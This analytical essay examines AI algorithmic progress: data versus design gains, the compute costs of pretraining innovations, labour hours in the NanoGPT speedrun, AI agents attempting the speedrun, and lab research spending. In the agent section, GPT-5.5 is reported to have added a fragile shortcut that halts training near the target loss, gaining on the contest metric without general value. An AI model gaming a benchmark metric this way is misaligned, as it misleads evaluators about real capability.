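Most of these methods count any improvement not due to extra computation as algorithmic. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that this name is misleading. Qwen3, a recent Chinese model, has nearly the same design as the much older Llama 2 but performs far better, which Millidge attributes mainly to its training data. Llama 2 was trained on largely unsorted web pages, whereas Qwen3's developers used large amounts of text and exercises resembling the tasks used to test models. Companies also spend heavily on such material. Two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion a year.

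Millidge admitted that this was mostly an impression from working in the field, and proposed testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same amount of computation. Patel and Han (2026) ran this experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They combined public model designs and data collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, used up to 10^19 FLOP per run, and compared the results on ten fairly easy tests. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold over the six years and better designs 3.7-fold.

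Multiplying these gains would give 44, but the newest design and newest data together improved efficiency by a factor of only 1.57 a year, or about 15-fold over the period. On these figures, adding the 2025 design to the 2025 data improved efficiency by just another 25%, while adding the data to the design improved it about fourfold. Because the gains overlap, as they did in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, they can't be divided exactly between data and algorithms.

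The experiment also favours data in some ways. Small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, whereas a large model may do better with more text, even if the average quality is lower. Patel and Han point out that many new designs mattered because they kept very large training runs from failing, which is no advantage in a small run. The results also depend on the tests. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes computer code, patents and scientific papers, scored worse than those trained on the older web pages, probably because few of the test questions drew on that material.

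In an online discussion of Millidge's essay, one reader objected that Gundlach and colleagues had explained nearly all of the 22,000-fold gain without data. A co-author of their paper replied that the team had measured loss rather than performance on tasks, and had never claimed that data made up the remainder. A model can become much better at answering exam questions without becoming much better at predicting Wikipedia, so scale can explain most of the fall in loss while data explains much of the rise in test scores.

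The falling cost of matching GPT-2 gives a rough idea of the combined effect. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000. In 2026, a small model called nanochat, which cost $73 to train, matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, a 600-fold saving. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning methods 5, more efficient programming 2.5 and better data 8. On these guesses, the three factors other than hardware cut the cost 100-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 1.9 a year.

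Another reader accepted Millidge's claim but thought that better data should still count as progress. Forecasters need to know whether automated researchers could produce such data faster. Patel and Han report researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that many past improvements came from filtering web pages in different ways and testing the results, which is work that AI systems could do. But filtering the same pages again can only help so much, and exercises written by paid experts take people's time. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow self-improving AI but probably would not stop its progress from accelerating.

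## The computing cost of individual AI innovations

AI systems doing research would still have to test new designs and data-filtering methods in trial runs, however quickly they thought of them. The computing power used to develop past innovations is therefore one guide to how fast such systems could work. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated this for 36 pretraining innovations. Half of them used less than 10^21 FLOP, which a single modern GPU can perform in about a month.

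### Thirty-six innovations

Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, wanted methods that developers had used, regardless of how often other researchers cited them. The list therefore comes from two leading open models of 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and from the earlier models they built on. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) notes that Llama's design strongly influenced later open models such as Qwen and Mistral. Many other developers therefore use the same methods. Companies produced 29 of the innovations and universities produced seven. Two ideas appear twice on the list because DeepSeek tested its own versions of them.

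For each innovation, Barnett used the original paper to estimate two quantities. The first is total FLOP, the computation for all the models the researchers trained for the paper, including variants with one component changed. The second is hardware capacity, the combined peak speed of all the chips they used, in trillions of FLOP per second (TFLOP/s). Some researchers supplied figures privately. Thirteen innovations have no estimate of hardware capacity.

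*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced a new kind of network, the transformer. Other innovations, such as AdamW and RMSNorm, are small changes to existing parts. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) introduced AdamW, which corrects the way a popular optimiser shrinks a network's weights during training. RMSNorm is a simpler way to keep the numbers inside a network at a steady size. Zhang and Sennrich (2019) found in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* that it cut running time by 7 to 64% with about the same accuracy.

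ZeRO and FlashAttention make better use of GPUs without changing the results. When many GPUs train a model together, each one normally keeps a full copy of the weights and the optimiser's records. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) gives each GPU only a share of this data, so the same machines can hold a much larger model. FlashAttention reduces the traffic between a GPU's fast and slow memory. In one test in *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022), FLOP rose by 13%, but memory traffic fell by 89% and the calculation ran 5.7 times as fast. The extra FLOP made FlashAttention slightly worse in terms of algorithmic efficiency, so Barnett's list covers more than the efficiency gains that Ho and colleagues measured.

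| Innovation | Authors | Total FLOP | Hardware capacity (TFLOP/s) | Time from publication to a leading language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (June 2017) | 8 | 4.0 × 10^19 | 85 | 12 months (GPT-1) |
| AdamW (November 2017) | 2 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 329 | 7 months (GPT-1) |
| RMSNorm (October 2019) | 2 | 1.4 × 10^20 | 149 | 26 months or less (Gopher) |
| ZeRO (October 2019) | 4 | Negligible | 50,000 | 4 months (Turing-NLG) |
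| FlashAttention (May 2022) | 5 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 | 9 months or less (LLaMA) |

ZeRO had the shortest delay before adoption, probably because its developers worked at Microsoft, which was building Turing-NLG. OpenAI adopted AdamW for GPT-1 within months, although Loshchilov and Hutter had tested it only on small images. RMSNorm took longest, even though its code was public and developers could easily replace the older method with it. DeepMind used RMSNorm in Gopher in December 2021, and Meta used it in the first LLaMA in February 2023, along with part of FlashAttention (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, *LLaMA*, 2023).

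Each delay ends when the model was published, so it includes the months developers spent training the model and writing it up. None of the delays involved new equipment on the scale of a chip factory. For a change as simple as RMSNorm, most of the delay was probably the time developers took to notice the method, trust it and start a new model. Faster researchers could shorten much of that time.

### The transformer in days and dollars

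Vaswani and colleagues trained their models on one machine with eight P100 GPUs. At its peak speed of 84.8 TFLOP/s, the machine would have needed about five and a half days to perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP.

In real training, chips run well below their peak speed. The paper gives training times of 12 hours for a base model and 3.5 days for a big one. It compares 20 English–German models, 19 of them variants of the base model. If each variant took 12 hours, training all the translation models, including two for English–French, took about 17 days. The chips would then have run at about a third of their peak speed. Vaswani and colleagues assumed a much higher speed when they calculated their training compute. Their method would give about 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP, nearly three times Barnett's total. Estimates for papers that give fewer details could easily be further off.

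Seventeen days on eight GPUs is about 3,300 GPU-hours. According to NVIDIA, Google Cloud cut its price for a P100 to $1.46 an hour in November 2017. At that price, the trials would have cost about $4,800. Earlier that year, when the team was probably still running its trials, TOP500's *Google Rolls Out GPU Cloud Service* found only one cloud company that offered P100s, at $4.95 an hour for a server. If each server held one P100, the trials would have cost about $16,000.

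The same computation would now cost about $66 on an H100, a newer GPU. The H100 has a peak speed of about 990 TFLOP/s, and MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* assumes that training achieves 40% of it, so one H100 would finish in 28 hours. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) puts the price of a one-year contract in March 2026 at $2.35 an hour. Part of the 70-fold saving since late 2017 comes from the H100 reaching its peak speed with less precise numbers than the P100 used. Small models might also use the newer chip less efficiently.

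Even at 2017 prices, the reported trials probably cost less than a month's pay for the eight researchers.

### Growth in computation per innovation

Barnett found that total FLOP per innovation grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), excluding innovations that used a negligible amount of computation. Hardware capacity grew 2.14-fold a year (1.44 to 2.76). Hardware price-performance rose only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper hardware explains a small part of the growth. At these rates, the computing cost of a typical innovation nearly doubled each year.

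This might mean that good ideas were becoming harder to find or test, or that researchers used more computation because they had more. Barnett found that papers with larger hardware capacity also tended to use more total FLOP, which fits the second explanation. The computation used for trials grew more slowly than the computation used to train language models, which rose about 4.6-fold a year between 2014 and 2023 by Ho and colleagues' figures.

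The choice of models also makes the trend steeper. DeepSeek's report, like most, cites its own company's work more readily than others' work, and five of the 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek. All five date from 2024, and four used more than 8 × 10^22 FLOP. A company about to spend heavily on a new model has good reason to test a method at large scale first, whereas the two university researchers behind RMSNorm had no need to.

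If the trends continued to 2028, then among innovations with non-negligible computation, the median would use 10^24 FLOP and the median hardware capacity would equal about 1,000 H100s. At the 2026 rental price, 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.7 million. A large AI company could afford many such projects, but few university groups could afford one.

### Small budgets and large clusters

Barnett also asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a limit on computing power. About half used no more FLOP than training GPT-2 did. Of the innovations with a hardware estimate, about half used no more capacity than that of eight H100s. Barnett concluded that such limits alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

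Nine of the 36 innovations used negligible computation. Most of these are faster ways to get a mathematically identical result, so researchers can run a few steps and measure speed and memory instead of training a whole model to see whether it still learns. But some of these short tests need very large clusters. Rajbhandari and colleagues tested ZeRO on 400 GPUs, and a related method called PTD-P used the equivalent of about 480 H100s, the largest capacity in the data. A small laboratory could have devised PTD-P without being able to test it at that scale.

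The share of innovations within the eight-H100 limit is probably too high, because the missing hardware figures are mostly for compute-intensive innovations. Of the 12 innovations that used more than 10^22 FLOP, ten have no hardware estimate. If those ten used more than eight H100s, as seems likely, the share within the limit falls to about 40%.

A count of innovations also gives small and large savings equal weight. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the growth in efficiency since 2012 to two changes, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. The Chinchilla experiments used 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP, about 2,600 times as much as the transformer, because the researchers wanted to know how the best balance of model size and data changes with scale. That much computation would cost about $170,000 at 2026 prices. A limit on computation at GPT-2's level would have allowed the transformer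 but not the Chinchilla experiments as DeepMind ran them.

### Missing trials

Published papers mostly describe the trials that worked. In their note on contributions, Vaswani and colleagues credit Niki Parmar with testing "countless model variants", far more than the 20 in their comparison. They also replaced their original codebase during the project. Barnett counts neither abandoned trials nor failed projects that never led to a paper. If ten teams each used the same amount of computing on a different idea and only one idea worked, the field's total would be ten times the published figure for that success.

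Researchers who introduce a method often leave the tests that need the most computation to others. Loshchilov and Hutter trained image networks with up to 26 million weights and wrote that researchers should verify the results on a wider range of tasks. The amount of computation used in later tests is occasionally known, as it is for fill-in-the-middle, a data innovation that trains a model to supply missing text from what comes before and after it. DeepSeek's later tests used more computation than the original experiments, 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP compared with 6.6 × 10^22.

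Large-scale tests are hard to avoid when a method helps only large models. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tested several innovations on small language models of two sizes. Together, the ones they expected to work at any scale made training up to 3.5 times as efficient. The ones they expected to need more computation made the smaller models worse and made roughly no difference to the larger ones. A laboratory that tested only at the smaller size would have rejected them.

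Barnett also leaves out the earlier research that each paper built on. The transformer, for example, combined attention, which researchers already used in translation, with existing methods for stabilising deep networks and splitting words into tokens. The data don't cover post-training or methods that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind kept secret, so they give little indication of a laboratory's total experimental compute.

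Because of all these omissions, the totals are a lower bound on the computation that researchers used. But the innovations may have required less than the totals, because people with plenty of computing power have little reason to save it. For example, a base transformer trained for 12 hours translated English into German better than any earlier system, and that run took about 3% of the 17 days. Someone who already knew the right design could have stopped there. Most of the other runs measured how much each part of the design contributed, which was useful to later researchers but was not needed to show that the transformer worked.

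Barnett expects researchers with less computing power to run smaller trials and abandon unpromising ones sooner. AI systems doing research might choose their trials even better, but they also would not know the right design in advance, so a figure as low as 3% is unrealistic for research as a whole.

### Ideas that waited for hardware

Over a longer period, a shortage of computing power may have delayed the ideas themselves. MIT FutureTech notes that many foundations of modern AI are much older than the systems that use them. In 1948 Claude Shannon showed how to predict what comes next in an English text from the preceding words. Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, a simple artificial neuron, in 1957 and was discussing deep networks by 1962. Several people found early versions of backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust a network's weights, before it came into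 general use in the mid-1980s.

MIT FutureTech argues that with faster computers, researchers would have seen sooner which of these ideas worked, and that good results would have attracted more people and money. Nobody can rerun history to test this, and it is easy in hindsight to pick out the early ideas that later succeeded. But people noticed the problem at the time. In a 1990 review of thirty years of work on neural networks, Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr wrote that slow computers kept the networks small.

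The transformer experiments used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which suggests when hardware stopped being the main obstacle to the idea. ENIAC, an American computer completed in 1946, managed about 500 FLOP per second and would have needed 2.5 billion years to do that much computation. Titan, the largest supercomputer of 2012, would have needed less than two hours at the speed MIT FutureTech assumes, and by the same estimates that time cost about $4,800 in 2026 dollars. Few AI researchers could use such a machine, but the computation was affordable five years before anyone published the transformer. Better ideas could not have made up for the lack of hardware for most of the twentieth century, but between 2012 and 2017 more or faster researchers might well have found the design sooner.

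Other innovations make sense only on particular hardware. FlashAttention combines two established techniques, and it was valuable because GPUs' arithmetic speed had grown faster than their memory speed. Rajbhandari and colleagues developed ZeRO because models had outgrown the memory of a single GPU. The weights of a model the size of GPT-2 take up 3 gigabytes, but training it takes at least 24 gigabytes. New chips and larger clusters keep creating such problems, along with opportunities to solve them.

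## The working hours behind an efficiency gain

Research papers often contain enough detail to estimate how much computation an innovation took, but they rarely report how many hours people worked on it. The best figures on working hours come from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests what AI systems can do, estimated in July 2026 that contestants had recently put in about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed.

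### From 45 minutes to under two

The competition grew out of a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In May 2024 the program took 45 minutes on eight H100 GPUs to train a model with 124 million weights, the size of the smallest GPT-2. Contestants use the same hardware but may change the network's design, the optimiser, the training schedule and the code that runs on the GPUs. Their models must reach the same loss, 3.28, on web pages that were not in the training data. Thirty-eight contributors had set 82 records by April 2026 and made training 33 times as fast.

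All the record-setting code is public. The same code takes slightly different times on different machines, so contestants rerun the previous record's code on their own machine and report how much faster their new code runs. In one case the old code took 86.74 seconds and the new code 86.22, so the maintainer subtracted 0.52 seconds from the official record.

In April 2026, a researcher at METR classified the first 77 records with the help of an AI coding tool. Together, those records had cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

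| Origin of the idea | Combined speedup | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or software library | 6.7-fold | A newer version of FlashAttention |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0-fold | A pattern of connections from image networks |
| Invented for the speedrun | 1.6-fold | The optimiser Muon |

Imported ideas brought more than half of the doublings in speed, and invented ones about a seventh. METR also rated how obvious each idea was, from shallow to deep. The shallow and moderate ideas made training 21 times as fast, which leaves a factor of about 1.5 for the deep ones. One contestant gained 30% just by switching to a newly released feature of PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks. Muon was the most influential of the deeper ideas, and the developers of two large Chinese models, GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, later adopted it.

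Muon was also the only invention among the first 20 records, all set before February 2025. A third of the later records were inventions. The early contestants were mostly catching up with methods published since GPT-2 came out in 2019, so the field was moving much more slowly than the competition's pace of about 6.5-fold a year. METR cites analyses by Hans Gundlach and Parker Whitfill, who both found that the FLOP needed to train such a model had fallen by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year. Spreading the 31-fold gain over the seven years from 2019 gives almost the same rate. The comparison is reasonable because nearly all the time saved in the speedrun came from doing fewer FLOP, not from running the GPUs closer to their peak speed.

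### Estimating the hours

To find out how much work the records took, METR interviewed two contributors who had set 25 of them and asked about six records in detail.

| Record | Speedup | Hours | Hours per 1% | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.7% | 25 | 36 | Exploring ideas, most of which failed |
| 38 | 0.3% | 16 | 53 | Tuning a method from a paper |
| 43 | 1.3% | 5 | 4 | Tuning a one-line change |
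| 46 | 2.0% | 40 | 20 | Reading papers and running experiments |
| 53 | 2.4% | 28 | 12 | Reformulating an old idea |
| 58 | 3.1% | 28 | 9 | Trying about 30 ideas to find one that worked |
| Total | 9.8% | 142 | 14 | |

For the other records, METR had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each record's code changes, discussion and test results and estimate how long one experienced engineer would have needed for the research, programming and experiments. METR told the model to allow for dead ends and to bear in mind that a short piece of code can take weeks of work. The estimates averaged 13 hours per record and 10 hours per 1% gain.

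For the six records in the interviews, these estimates totaled about 90 hours instead of 142. METR therefore multiplied all the estimates by 142/90, or 1.58, which raised the average to 16 hours per 1% and the total for all 82 records to about 1,650 hours. At $150 an hour, equivalent to an annual salary of $300,000, that comes to about $250,000. This figure is notional, since many contestants worked unpaid in their spare time.

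The work needed for each 1% efficiency gain rose sharply around record 19, in early 2025. Until then, contestants had put in work worth about $50,000, and each 1% had taken about an hour and 20 minutes, worth about $200. Afterwards, each 1% took about 16 hours, worth about $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

The totals allow a rough check of the later figure. After record 19, contestants cut the training time by 57% with about $200,000 worth of work. Successive gains of 1% multiply, so counting them requires logarithms. The remaining time was 43% of the original, and −ln(0.43) is 0.84, or about 84 gains of 1%. Dividing $200,000 by 84 gives about $2,400 per 1% gain.

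By the same method, doubling the speed takes about 69 gains of 1%, since ln 2 is 0.69. At 16 hours each, that is about 1,100 hours, or a little over half a year of full-time work for one person. Before record 19, a doubling took only about 90 hours.

The correction factor is a large source of error because it rests on six records. Its 95% confidence interval is 1.07 to 2.62, or 740 to 1,800 hours for a doubling. This range does not account for work that both the contributors and the language model left out.

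### Failed ideas, borrowed ideas and computing bills

Both contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed. For record 34, one of them explored for about 20 hours before finding a promising hypothesis, then tuned it in three to five hours. Carrying out a good idea was usually quick, and one late record took 10 minutes.

A leading contestant gives similar advice in *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025). The contestant first tried to predict whether an idea would work, but found it more productive to test anything plausible and study the result. In their view, the best way to have a good idea is to have 20 bad ones first. They did not work in AI and had been looking at language models for only six months, in their free time.

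Original ideas seem to take more work than borrowed ones. The language model estimated that an imported idea took about two hours per 1% gain and an invented one about eight times as long. But METR had told the model that inventions probably required a lot of exploration, which may have produced part of the difference. In the interviews, the three records that drew on outside papers took more work for each 1% gain than the other three. They took 61 hours for a total gain of 3.6%, or 17 hours per 1%, compared with 13 hours per 1% for the others. All six records date from after the early rush of imports, when the easiest methods to borrow had probably already been used.

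Computing cost much less than labor. Each of the two contributors spent $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across all their records, or about $280 per record, while the average 24 hours of work on a record was worth $3,600. Contestants typically tried out ideas on a single GPU and used all eight only for the final tests. One told METR that "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." At the 2026 rental price of $2.35 an hour for an H100, training the model once in 1.43 minutes on eight H100s costs about 45 cents, so people could afford to test many ideas that failed.

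### Why the cost did not rise

METR found that each 1% gain took roughly the same number of hours as the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, although one would expect the hours to rise as contestants used up the easier ideas. The two contributors also said that later gains had not taken them longer. Good ideas were becoming harder to find, they said, but they also had better tools for running experiments and a better sense of what would work, which made up for it. A steady number of hours could therefore hide growing difficulty, and newcomers without this experience might have found that each gain took longer.

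In the Jones law with λ = 1, the hours needed for each 1% grow as A^β. If they stay the same while A doubles, β is about 0, which would let a constant team sustain exponential progress. METR doubts that the hours would stay so steady over a wider range, and a single doubling is a short range for estimating β. If β were 0.5, the hours per 1% would rise by only 41% over that doubling, for example from 13 to 18. They varied from 4 to 53 in the interviews, so an increase of that size would be very hard to detect.

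The whole history gives a very different estimate. Contestants achieved the first 14-fold speedup with $50,000 worth of work and the remaining 2.3-fold with $200,000. If these two totals followed the same equation, β would be about 1.9 and r about 0.5. This β is too high because the early total leaves out the years that researchers elsewhere spent developing the imported methods. Including that work would raise the cost of the early gains, so the later increase in cost would be smaller.

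The language model's estimates are weak evidence too. They are almost unrelated to the size or date of a speedup. METR sees no trend in them, but there would also be no trend if the model could not tell hard work from easy work. For record 46, the model estimated about 7 hours before correction, whereas the contributor remembered 40. METR concludes that the effort required stayed steady, but calls this conclusion very weak.

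METR's total leaves out about 500 hours that one contributor spent over a year thinking about ideas and discussing them with others. Divided among that person's 18 records, this adds 28 hours to each, more than the average of 24 hours per record from the interviews. If other contestants did as much background thinking, each 1% gain took about twice as many hours as METR estimated.

People who tried and failed to set a record do not appear either. The record stayed close to three minutes from January to July 2025, then fell by more than 20% in three months. If many people were trying without success in the first half of the year, METR's estimate is too low, but if few were trying, the pause had little effect on the work needed for each 1% gain. Ten contributors achieved 90% of the total speedup, which METR finds somewhat reassuring because it suggests that a small group did most of the work,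 though it doesn't show how many others tried and failed.

It is also unclear how much of the work would help large models. Muon did, but some improvements depend on details of the competition. For example, the program ran noticeably faster with 56 or 72 of one kind of adjustable number than with 64, possibly because of how GPUs read memory. The biggest historical gains in training efficiency came from innovations that save more at larger scales, and contestants working with a fixed model size have little reason to look for them. Testing an idea on a large model also costs far more than 45 cents, so the hours per 1% at an AI company could be quite different.

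### AI agents on the same task

Four of the records from late 2025 and early 2026 credit both an AI agent and a person. METR classed all four ideas as shallow or moderate, as it did many of the human ideas from the same period. One of the agents found that the program had been ignoring a setting, a mistake people had missed for months. The agents' developers did not disclose how much computation the agents used or how many attempts failed.

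To compare costs more fairly, METR ran agents based on six models, starting from record 78. Each could spend up to about $10,000 over five days, including on running the model and renting GPUs. The agents could use 32 H100s at once. Experiments accounted for 70 to 90% of most agents' spending.

METR reran the results many times to rule out chance and found that Claude Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no improvement, although both seemed to at first. At METR's rate of $2,500 per 1%, people would have made training about 4% faster for $10,000.

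METR summarises such results as an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and people achieve the same improvement. Agents do better on smaller budgets and people do better on larger ones, because the agents find a few improvements quickly and then run out of useful ideas. Four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300, and the other two had horizons of zero. The results depend strongly on the assumed cost of human work:

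| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If people's uncounted thinking time doubled the cost of a 1% gain to $5,000, both horizons would be well above METR's main estimates. METR believes its set-up led the agents to run too many experiments. Running fewer would lower their costs, but METR did not expect it to increase their maximum speedup.

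The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the improvements and would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, but described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs" that would do little for other models. Others were too fragile to accept. For example, GPT-5.5 stopped updating part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target, which saved time in the competition but would be of little use elsewhere.

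METR's comparison leaves out several newer models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and does not measure people and AI working together, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR expects people who use AI well to do better than people or AI alone, but it found in earlier research that AI help can also make people less productive.

OpenAI has tested newer models on a version of the speedrun with one H100. The score is the percentage by which an agent cuts the training time, and the best human solution scores 72.38%. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did substantially better than GPT-5.5, and in September that GPT-6 Astra did better still. But the test starts from a November 2024 record, and the scores may partly reflect memory. METR had discarded its own runs that started from that record because the models had already learned some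 of the later improvements. OpenAI doesn't report the cost per 1% improvement.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026) compares 18 models, including most of those METR left out, on a related contest to reduce the number of training steps instead of the training time. Contestants mainly change the optimiser and the training schedule. The agents started from 3,290 steps, and each had eight H200 GPUs and no internet access. The human record was 2,600 steps.

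| Model | Best result in steps | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |

The strongest agents' advantage was in running experiments rather than inventing methods. They repeated borderline tests, returned to ideas that had failed under earlier settings and removed changes that no longer helped. Most models got at least three attempts, and Prime Intellect continued only the most promising. After a day, two attempts by the same model typically differed by about 54 steps, so the smaller gaps in the table could be due to chance. Fable 5's lead is much larger than this typical difference.

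Fable 5's best run lasted nearly nine days and used about 1,700 GPU-hours. At the H100 price, those hours would cost about $3,900, excluding the cost of the model itself and the abandoned attempts. The reduction in steps equals about 19 gains of 1%. At METR's later rate of $2,500 per 1% gain, people's work on the whole reduction would be worth about $47,000. At the earlier rate, for mostly imported ideas, it would be worth $3,800. The lower figure is probably the better comparison, since every method that helped Fable 5 and the other agents resembled something already published. The comparison is still rough because METR's rates are for training time, not steps.

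Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that tested directly whether agents could find new ideas. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 made about 10,000 training runs and used 14,000 GPU-hours. The Opus agent needed 2,930 steps, beating the human record at the time of 2,990, by building on methods that people had published during the contest. In a separate round, the agents could test only ideas that passed a novelty check, and neither improved on the baseline.

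## What AI laboratories spend, and whether computing can be replaced by researchers

Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun put in work worth far more than the computing power they used. At large AI companies, computing costs more than labour. In 2025 Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research and development, and $2.9 billion on staff and all other expenses, excluding the computing used to serve customers. If research needs that much computing, machine researchers that think much faster than people might spend most of their time waiting for chips. How much they could speed up progress depends on whether better thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Economists have tried to measure this and got contradictory results.

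### Staff and computing budgets

AI companies publish little about their finances, so Epoch AI could break down the spending of only three. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies, disclosed their spending when they sold shares to the public in January 2026. Anthropic's figures come from press reports and are partly projected.

| Spending in millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
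|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for research and development | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Computing for customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other | Included above | 86 | 48 |

If every employee did research, researchers would account for 25% of combined spending on staff and research computing at MiniMax, 28% at Z.ai and at most 41% at Anthropic. Researchers' true shares are lower, because some employees sell products or run the business.

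Staff made up a similar share of the cost of earlier models. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated the cost of developing GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. They calculated staff costs by multiplying the number of contributors in each model's report by assumed pay and working time. They put typical pay at $330,000 a year and, for most models, assumed that a typical contributor spent 20% of full-time hours on the project. On these assumptions, staff made up 29 to 49% of the total, or 19 to 33% excluding company stock given to employees. Energy made up 2 to 6%, and hardware most of the rest.

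Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading AI laboratories doubled or tripled each year between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to 8,000 during 2026, according to People Matters' *OpenAI to grow workforce by nearly 80% in 2026* (2026). None of these figures separates researchers from other staff, and OpenAI was hiring partly to sell more to businesses. Epoch AI's database *AI companies* also counts staff differently between companies. It includes OpenAI's support staff but only the main AI division of Google, and it leaves out contractors who produce training data.

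Spending on computing has grown faster still. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on it in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. It puts the growth at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. That is over $6 million for each of the 8,000 employees it planned to have, though much of the computing is used to serve customers.

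The world's supply of AI chips may eventually limit this growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that total AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. The leading laboratories' capacity has so far grown faster than the total because they have taken a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI points out that their share cannot keep rising forever, and that spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

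### Experiments and final training runs

Only part of the research computing goes into the models that companies release. To estimate how much, Epoch AI started from reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in 2024. These listed $3 billion for training that year and $1 billion for research computing, which was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it estimated that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research computing in 2024 and $5 billion on both together.

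It then estimated the cost of the final training runs behind the models OpenAI released or announced between April 2024 and March 2025. The largest run was GPT-4.5's, which it estimated used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 GPUs for 90 to 165 days. At $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, values near the middle of these ranges give a cost of about $400 million. It put the total for all the final runs at about $480 million, just under 10% of the $5 billion.

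Denain and Wu (2026) repeated the exercise in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, using disclosures by MiniMax and Z.ai. They estimated the FLOP behind each released model and converted them into dollars, using a range of GPU prices and assuming that chips ran at 15 to 35% of their peak speed in the main part of training. By this estimate, final runs took 22.6% of research computing at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, although both companies spent less than 5% as much as OpenAI. Cunningham and colleagues report that Morrison and two co-authors found similar proportions for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

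The remaining computing went into trials at various scales, models the companies never released, basic research and generating synthetic training data, so not all of it was experimental in the narrow sense. The proportions are also shares of spending. Chips often sit idle between trials or while engineers look for a fault, so experiments probably use a smaller share of the FLOP than of the money.

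Cottier and colleagues had assumed much less experimentation. They estimated that developing a model took between 1.2 and 4 times as much computing in total as its final run, whereas OpenAI's total was about ten times that of its final runs. Part of the difference is scope, since they looked at single models and OpenAI's total covers all its research. Even so, a laboratory's whole research programme evidently needs far more computing than one would infer from its best-known models.

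A company that follows others should need fewer experiments, because it can learn from its competitors which ideas work. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits this, but Z.ai's doesn't. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu could only estimate that its training cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, final runs would account for about 12% of MiniMax's research computing, close to the share at Z.ai, though this calculation still includes the research for Hailuo.

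### AI agents in the laboratory

Laboratories now also use a lot of computing to run AI systems that help with research. OpenAI (2026) reported in September that its median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day by mid-August, at the prices it charges customers. Researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day. Agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day a person worked, whereas before June they had run for less total time than people worked.

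According to the programmer Simon Willison's (2026) description of OpenAI's chart, the median had risen from close to zero in February to about $150 in June. He guessed that the jump in late July came when employees got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI found that spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month.

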